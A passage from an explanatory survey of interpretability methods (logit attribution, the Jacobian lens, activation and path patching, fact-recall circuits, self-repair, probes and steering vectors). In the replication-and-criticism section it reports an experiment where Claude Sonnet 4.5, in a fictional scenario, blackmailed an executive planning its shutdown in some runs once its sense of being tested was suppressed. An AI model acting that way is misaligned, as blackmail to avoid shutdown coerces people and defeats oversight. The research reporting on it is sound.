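and each term belongs to one source token. The same calculation works for a single token's logit if we replace u_a − u_b with that token's unembedding vector. For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues compared how much of a head's contribution to the correct answer came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They called it a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times as large, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

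Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject even when the prompt calls for a different fact. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit for "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits for many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the top few relation heads with values from other runs did not reduce performance on average. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last position, taken together, mostly raise the logits for answers of the right type.

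Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5. Neither test is enough alone, but the total is positive only for multiples of 6.

Their results also show a gap in earlier circuit studies. In the task about John and Mary, researchers usually measure the difference between the two names' logits. This difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so researchers can use it to explain why the model chose Mary over John but not why it produced a name at all.

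The split by source token, like an attention pattern, shows only which position a head read from, so a contribution "from the relation" may include information that earlier heads copied there from the subject. The researchers warn that this problem is likely to be worse in longer texts, where models move more information between positions.

### The Jacobian lens

A model answering a question in two steps may represent something it is not about to write, such as the name of an animal when the answer is the animal's number of legs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) designed a lens for such cases. They mostly studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

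Their lens measures how a small change to the stream at one layer would change the final vectors at the same position and later ones. To first order, this effect is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Each row of W_U J is a direction in the stream associated with one token. Adding more of that direction to the stream makes the model, on average, more likely to produce the token now or later.

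The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both use one matrix per layer. The tuned lens is fitted to predict the final outputs that usually accompany a given vector, while the Jacobian lens estimates what a slight increase in one direction would change. On questions with an unstated middle step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead, and they preferred even the plain logit lens for finding the step.

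The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few of these token directions, usually at most 25. It is not a subspace in the usual sense, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the directions together may span the whole stream. The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the stream's variance in any layer. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network, abstract concepts in the middle, and next-token predictions in the last few layers.

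### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers swapped the amounts of two token directions in a vector and left the part at right angles to both unchanged. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for example, would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative of the same kind produced the corresponding answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

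Swapping the middle concept, "spider", started to work about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which supports two separate steps. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each middle concept without the lens, from a difference in means. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately in 90 questions.

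| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the difference in means | 61% |
| Remainder of the difference in means | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Some of this contrast follows from the method, because the lens selects directions that affect the output. But that selection would more easily explain why a model says "ant" after the swap than why it answers 6.

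A model can also use one direction to answer several questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. However, in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

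### Replication and criticism

Anthropic invited outside responses to the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators. They computed the lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts but not those on poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because they made errors or used a weaker model.

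In their two-step questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the middle concepts. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He finds the original evidence convincing, but his test doesn't show whether Qwen takes two steps on these questions. The evidence that a model takes two steps still comes from Claude, whose weights are not public.

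Nanda also questions an experiment on test awareness. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model also wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs after the removal, down from 71%. The removal may therefore have changed the model's behaviour by keeping those words out of its written reasoning, which then influenced what it did next.

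The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious by entering a limited store that many brain processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the J-space. But they point out that recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer makes a single pass through its layers for each token. The theory also usually assumes that the rest of the system consists of separate modules, and four philosophers and consciousness researchers add in the same commentary that the paper does not show this for the model. These objections concern the comparison with the brain and do not affect the swap results.

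### What these readings miss

Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path from a component's write to the unembedding. A previous-token head can therefore score zero even when copying depends on it. A head can also score high even though removing it has little effect, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. The Jacobian lens includes paths through later layers, but it averages over many texts, so it can miss a path that matters in one particular context.

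A correct reading does not show that the model is using the information for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages, including one in Spanish, and the lens showed the passage's language about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the stream changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued in fluent Spanish when it only had to continue the passage.

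The model can also use information that the lens does not show. Claude broke lines at roughly the right width while the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping number directions did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and the same kind of swap changed the answer.

All of these lenses describe a vector in terms of single tokens, so they work poorly for a concept that has no token of its own. Which concepts have one depends partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda and his collaborators found that these tokens appeared in the lens output when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Subtracting the tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although they call the result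 preliminary and have not ruled out other explanations. They suspect that English-language models contain similar representations, which a lens limited to single English tokens could not show.

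## Tracing which positions and heads carry the information

The lenses show what the stream contains at a position, but not which earlier positions or heads supplied it. To find the source, researchers change internal values at chosen places and measure the effect on the output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher records the model's internal values on one prompt, then copies one of them, such as the output of one head at one position, into the run on the other prompt. The remaining layers compute as usual.

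A common measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that it rises to 1 when the researcher patches one head's clean output into the corrupted run. The recovered fraction is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

so this head's output restores 60% of the gap. The fractions for different heads need not add up to one. If a later head passes on what an earlier head wrote, both get credit for the same information.

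The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose two heads each copy the right name and either is enough. Patching either head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, so this test finds both. Patching either head's corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still copies the name. If the model needs both heads, only the second test finds them.

Patching every component in turn is slow. With n prompts and k components it takes on the order of nk runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let L be the measure, c a component's value in the run that the researcher wants to change, and c* its value in the other run. Then

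L(c*) − L(c) ≈ (c* − c) · ∂L/∂c

A single backward pass gives this gradient for every component, so the whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

The estimate assumes that the measure changes in a straight line. Suppose moving a fraction λ of the way from c to c* lowers L by 4λ − 2λ². The slope at the start is 4, so the estimated drop is 4, but the real drop is 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports such errors for connections between components, where the estimates correlated only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between c and c*. In the example, the slopes at λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75 are 3 and 1, and their average gives the correct drop of 2.

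### Path patching

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including its effects through later components. Path patching changes the component's output only in the input to chosen later components, called receivers. A receiver's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the researcher can replace one term of that sum for one receiver and leave it unchanged for the others.

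Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In their version, the change can travel from a head to its receiver directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads. They first used the logits as the receiver to find the heads that affect them directly. They then used those heads' queries, keys and values as the next receivers, and continued backwards through the network.

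### The indirect-object circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to produce the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gave that name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues made corrupted prompts by replacing the names in these sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

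They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The table describes them for the example sentence, where the last position is "to".

| Class of head | Reads from | Writes to | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | First "John" | The token after it | The fact that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | First "John" | Second "John" | A signal that the name is a repeat, with the position of the first occurrence |
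| Induction | The token after the first "John" | Second "John" | The same signal, found by induction |
| S-inhibition | Second "John" | Last position | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "Mary" | Last position | The name "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | The names | Last position | The names with reversed sign, which lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Last position | The name "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

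Several checks support these descriptions. The three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, and they wrote more in a name's direction when they attended to it more. The researchers also passed the vectors at names' positions through each head's OV matrix and then the unembedding. For the name movers, the name at that position was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

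The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affect the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal contains both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, but position matters more. The researchers replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences in which the signal indicated a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads usually help to predict the next token, but here they help to supply the position signal. The later *Talking Heads* study found narrow channels between these heads that also carried position.

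To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. This experiment left the MLPs intact. The model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

A circuit can also perform well while leaving out heads that the model uses. To test for this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that would make them differ most found some for which their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference before any heads were removed.

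If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse the model. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same classes of head in GPT-2 medium. It also studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. Where the name task uses S-inhibition heads, the colour task uses heads that copy the content of the question to the last position. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly.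 Adjusting four heads to work as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7% and changed the name movers' attention as expected from the circuit.

### How a model recalls a fact

The answer in the name task is already in the text, but to complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to produce "Apple" from what it learned in training. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). It used about 1,200 facts for each model, all of which that model completed correctly.

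Their main method was attention knockout. To stop position i from attending to position j, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer. This makes the attention weight zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer might otherwise get through in the next.

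Blocking attention from the last position to the relation ("is owned by") lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45% at most. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop occurred at later layers, in the middle to upper part of the model. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token, the only subject token that can attend to the whole name.

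By that stage, the vector at this position contains many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and checked the top 50 tokens against Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in those paragraphs. Deleting the output of ten successive early MLPs at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while deleting attention output lowered it by less than 30%.

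Attention heads then extract the answer. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, and 76.7% of those to GPT-J, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. For MLPs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply passing on the subject's top token. Replacing the subject's vector in later attention layers with the one from an early layer reduced extraction by up to half, so extraction depends on the earlier MLPs.

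Some of the facts seem to be stored in the heads' own weights. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the ten strongest outputs when some head's OV matrix was applied to one of the subject's tokens. These heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45. The test uses token embeddings in place of the richer vectors the heads actually receive, so it only approximates what they do.

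Part of the measured drop is unrelated to facts. Blocking the first position hurts these models whatever token is there, probably because many heads attend to it by default. When the first position was left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, but the two stages stayed in the same order.

Knockout shows when the last position needs to read the relation, but not how the model uses it. Geva and colleagues suggest that the relation acts as a query that selects one fact about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues find relation heads that raise the logits of many answers of the right type, and they describe a sum of partial evidence instead. Blocking the relation should hurt the model's predictions under both accounts, so the knockout result doesn't distinguish them.

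### Other languages and other architectures

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in three multilingual models with 3.7 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, the subject mattered most in the later layers, and the pattern was similar across languages. The clear order of relation first and subject second did not reappear. In XGLM, blocking the other tokens did the most damage in early layers but still had an effect in the last layers, while in EuroLLM and mT5 the damage peaked both early and late. MLPs played a larger part in extracting answers in XGLM and EuroLLM, except in English, where attention dominated as it does in GPT-2 XL.

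Fierro and colleagues also copied the last position's vector from an English prompt into a run on a prompt in another language. The copied vector determined which relation the model applied to the subject of the new prompt. In XGLM and EuroLLM, vectors from later layers also determined the language of the answer. These models therefore seem to determine the relation before they determine the answer's language.

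The relation may also reach the last position less reliably outside English. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens on Llama-3.2-3B to check whether a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top reading at that position. At layer 16, this was true of 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Because this test reads activations rather than knocking anything out, the relation might still be present in a form that the lens does not show.

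Mamba models have no attention heads, but Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted the method to them. A Mamba layer keeps a running state s, which it updates from the input u at each position:

sₜ₊₁ = Aₜ sₜ + Bₜ uₜ

The layer then computes its output y from that state:

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

Unrolling these equations gives the output at position i as a sum over earlier inputs. The contribution of position j is the product of Cᵢ, all the A matrices in between, and Bⱼ uⱼ. The coefficient of uⱼ is comparable to an attention weight, so the researchers could set it to zero for a chosen pair of positions. The other coefficients then stay the same, whereas the remaining attention weights would change to compensate.

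On 672 facts that all the models knew, blocking subject information in the later-middle layers hurt Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 alike. GPT-2 depended on the relation in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers. Mamba also showed no special sensitivity to the first position. The late transfer of subject information therefore carries over from the English transformers, but the whole sequence of steps does not.

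When Endy and colleagues used a knockout to stop Mamba-1's last position from reading its own input in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. An intervention can evidently push a model into a state that does not occur in ordinary runs, so even a large change in probability needs careful interpretation.

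### Heads that take over from one another

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, the backup name movers, had begun to affect the logits directly. Before the removal, four of the eight strongest backup heads behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to the repeated one.

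The researchers suspected that dropout was responsible, since it switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. In their examples, when they replaced the output of one attention layer, such as layer 18, with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less.

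Direct logit attribution and ablation disagree about how important a component is because later components compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the loss from ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. Without compensation, the loss should be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later components of input.

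Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. In some cases the model did better without the head.

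Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP. As in the Colosseum example, removing a write usually lowers the divisor in normalisation, so every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. When they replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with output from other text, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. It shrank on all of those tokens when they set the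 output to zero.

A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant, as with the copying heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the whole group is a better test, but finding every member is hard, as the search in the indirect-object circuit shows.

### Choosing the corruption and the measure

The replacement value determines what a test can detect. Wang and colleagues averaged a head's output over the sentences with three different names so that the average would not signal that some name was repeated. An average over sentences from the task itself would have signalled this, because those sentences always repeat a name. The swap of "Mary" for "John" in the opening example has a similar limit. Both of its prompts repeat a name, so it can find heads that record which name is repeated, but not heads that detect whether any name is repeated.

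Setting a component's output to zero also removes constant parts that later components may rely on. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit purely through normalisation, even when the head had been adding to that logit.

The output measure also matters, because probability does not rise evenly with the logit. With two candidates, raising the logit difference by 2 takes the probability from 50% to 88%, or from 1% to about 7%. Fierro and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored one clean value at a time, a method also used to choose where to edit a model's weights. In EuroLLM, attention at the subject's last token seemed to matter more than the MLPs at the last position when they measured probability. They judged that probability overstated the attention's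 effect, so they based their conclusions on logits.

### How consistent and specific circuits are

Most circuit studies test whether removing a circuit damages a behaviour and whether the circuit alone can produce it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also test whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks, including the name task, addition and science questions, in five open models with two to four billion parameters.

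For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. They did this once for attention heads and whole MLPs, and once for individual MLP neurons. They also compared two scoring methods: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

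| Units and scoring method | Share of each example's set covered by the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

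Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit does nearly as much harm. Few of the neurons in neuron circuits recur across examples, but these circuits are specific, except on the name task, where removing the task's own circuit did not change accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

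The choice of scoring method changed the circuits considerably. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either, whereas the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%.

These results make shared components weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, including the 25 shared heads in GPT-2 medium. The comparison is not direct, though, because Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, while much of the overlap here comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were whole MLPs, and one of the three heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. Merullo and colleagues also have stronger evidence than overlap. When they adjusted four heads that had not been helping with the colour task, the name movers, most of which both tasks share, responded as predicted.

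### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes the computation on a single prompt, so the same units don't need to recur across examples. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs in which only a few features are active at each position. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later layers. For each prompt they study, they add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the real MLPs.

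The researchers then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values from the original run. Every route from one feature to another is now linear, so they can calculate its strength exactly. If feature s has activation a and writes direction w at position j, and feature t reads direction r at position i, the contribution through a single head is

a × Aᵢⱼ × (r · W_OV w)

The graph adds up such contributions over all routes and keeps the strongest connections. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones in the real model changed its answer to "Sacramento". Such interventions are necessary because the graph is exact only for the substitute model with its attention patterns fixed.

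Because Aᵢⱼ is fixed, the graph also does not explain where a head attends. Like the linear version of the two-layer model, it would leave out the previous-token head in the "Ada Lovelace" example. A graph of the name task would likewise leave out the S-inhibition heads, because they act through the name movers' queries.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). They write the streams at the reading position i and the source position j as sums of features. Let feature m have activation aₘ and direction fₘ at i, and let feature n have activation bₙ and direction gₙ at j. Leaving out the constant divisor, error terms and biases, the attention score is

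score = Σ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ)

with one term for every pair of features. In the "Ada" example, the largest term should pair "the current token is Ada" at i with "the previous token was Ada" at j. The method also divides each connection in the graph among the heads that carry it, so a researcher can pick out a head and then find the pairs of features that made it attend where it did.

The sum explains the score at one position, but the attention weight there also depends on the scores at all the other positions. If the pair of "Ada" features gives position 2 a score of 6 and every other position scores 0, the head attends almost entirely to position 2. If another position also scores 6, each gets about half of the attention, even though the sum for position 2 is the same.

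## Finding a direction tied to a behaviour

Patching and attribution graphs explain what a model does on particular prompts, but a behaviour such as flattering the user can occur in thousands of different conversations. To study it, researchers usually look for one direction in the residual stream that accompanies the behaviour in all of them.

Researchers begin with contrasting examples, such as replies that flatter the user and replies to the same questions that don't. They choose a layer and record the residual stream there, for example at the last token of the prompt or averaged over the reply's tokens. Each example then gives one vector, and the researchers compute a direction that distinguishes the two groups of vectors. Finally, they test the direction on new examples. They can check whether its dot product with the stream predicts which replies flatter, or whether adding it to the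 stream makes the model flatter more. A direction may pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Difference in means and probe weights

The simplest choice is the difference in means, where h is the recorded vector:

v = (mean of h over flattering replies) − (mean of h over plain replies)

A linear probe instead learns weights w and a constant b that make

p(flattering) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

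close to 1 for flattering replies and close to 0 for plain ones. The direction is w, scaled to length one. Probes became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used them to find out whether a layer's vectors contained information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence.

The two methods can give different directions on the same data. Suppose the stream has only two entries, a and b. Entry b is 1 for a long reply and −1 for a short one. Entry a equals b + 2 if the reply flatters and b otherwise.

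| Reply | (a, b) | Along the difference in means, (1, 0) | Along the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, long | (3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Flattering, short | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Plain, long | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Plain, short | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The flattering replies average (2, 0) and the plain ones (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). A short flattering reply and a long plain one get the same score along this direction, so no threshold separates the groups. A probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups uses (1, −1)/√2, which separates them by subtracting the effect of length from entry a. Its weights on a and b are equal in size, even though b has nothing to do with flattery.

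The difference in means is the better vector to add here, even though the probe is the better detector. Adding (2, 0) to the two plain replies gives (3, 1) and (1, −1), which are the vectors of flattering replies of the same lengths. Adding (1, −1) would also give the plain replies a flattering score on the probe, but it produces (2, 0) and (0, −2). Neither vector occurs in the data, and b has changed although the length of the reply has not.

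### Trained vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also search for a vector by its effect on the output. They add a vector v to the stream at one layer, keep the model's weights fixed, and use gradient descent to choose the v that minimises

L(v) = −Σ log p(desired output | prompt, h + v)

Researchers can find a direction by using gradient descent to train a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes a desired output more probable. This method requires examples of the desired output but no contrasting group, and it directly optimises what the researcher wants to change. However, gradient descent can settle on any vector that raises the output's probability, including one that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text.

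A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the stream vectors at one layer from a small number of active features:

h ≈ c + Σ aⱼ fⱼ

Here c is a constant vector, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers train each autoencoder on one part of a model while keeping the model's weights frozen. They can then search for features that are more active in flattering replies. In the example above, an autoencoder might find separate features for flattery and length. It might also spread flattery over several features, or have no feature for it.

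### Probing attention heads for truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose which attention heads to change, then compared several directions for changing them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Pairing each question with true and false answers gave 5,918 examples. They ran LLaMA-7B on each question-answer pair and recorded every head's output at the last token, before the output matrix returns it to the stream.

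They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance (50%), while the best reached 83.3%. A single probe on the outputs of all the heads together did only slightly better, at 84.4%.

The researchers then shifted the outputs of the best heads at every token the model generated:

head output ← head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the chosen direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. The main score in the next table is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column shows how much the shift changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

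| Direction | Truthful × informative | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference in means helped most, as the two-entry example suggests. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction and found that the model tolerated larger shifts along the difference in means, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model more. The comparison also covers only one model and one benchmark.

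All the scores in the table come from questions that the researchers did not use to compute the directions. With the same directions and settings, accuracy also rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, so the effect was not entirely specific to TruthfulQA.

For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But for LLaMA-7B itself, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than shifting the heads. When each method could use 5% of the questions, prompting scored 49.5%, shifting the heads scored 43.5%, and using both scored 51.4%.

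Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, with weights at right angles to the first probe's. It still did better than chance, so information about truthfulness occupied more than one direction. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in many chat models.

### Vectors that carry a task

A model can also represent which task it is doing. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", it must infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry this information to the last token.

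For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hid the task, and patched in one head's average at a time. A head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over all the tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the ten with the highest scores. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

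vₜ = Σ āₕ,ₜ

The researchers added this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, and measured accuracy on six tasks. They included only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

| Model and addition | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average of the whole stream at one layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
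| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Selecting heads made a large difference when the prompt had no examples. The average of the whole stream presumably contains much about the prompts besides the task.

The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Under the logit lens, the vector for making nouns plural gives plural nouns, but the one for English-to-French translation gives nonsense. Two vectors with the same logit-lens output can also have very different effects. Todd and colleagues optimised new vectors to match the originals' output over the whole vocabulary. The new translation vector did nearly as well as the original (42.0% against 44.7%), but the new vector for naming a country's capital reached only 29.0%, against 83.2% for the original.

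Some function vectors combine by addition. The researchers took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples of that task. The same method failed for translating the last word, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from ten examples.

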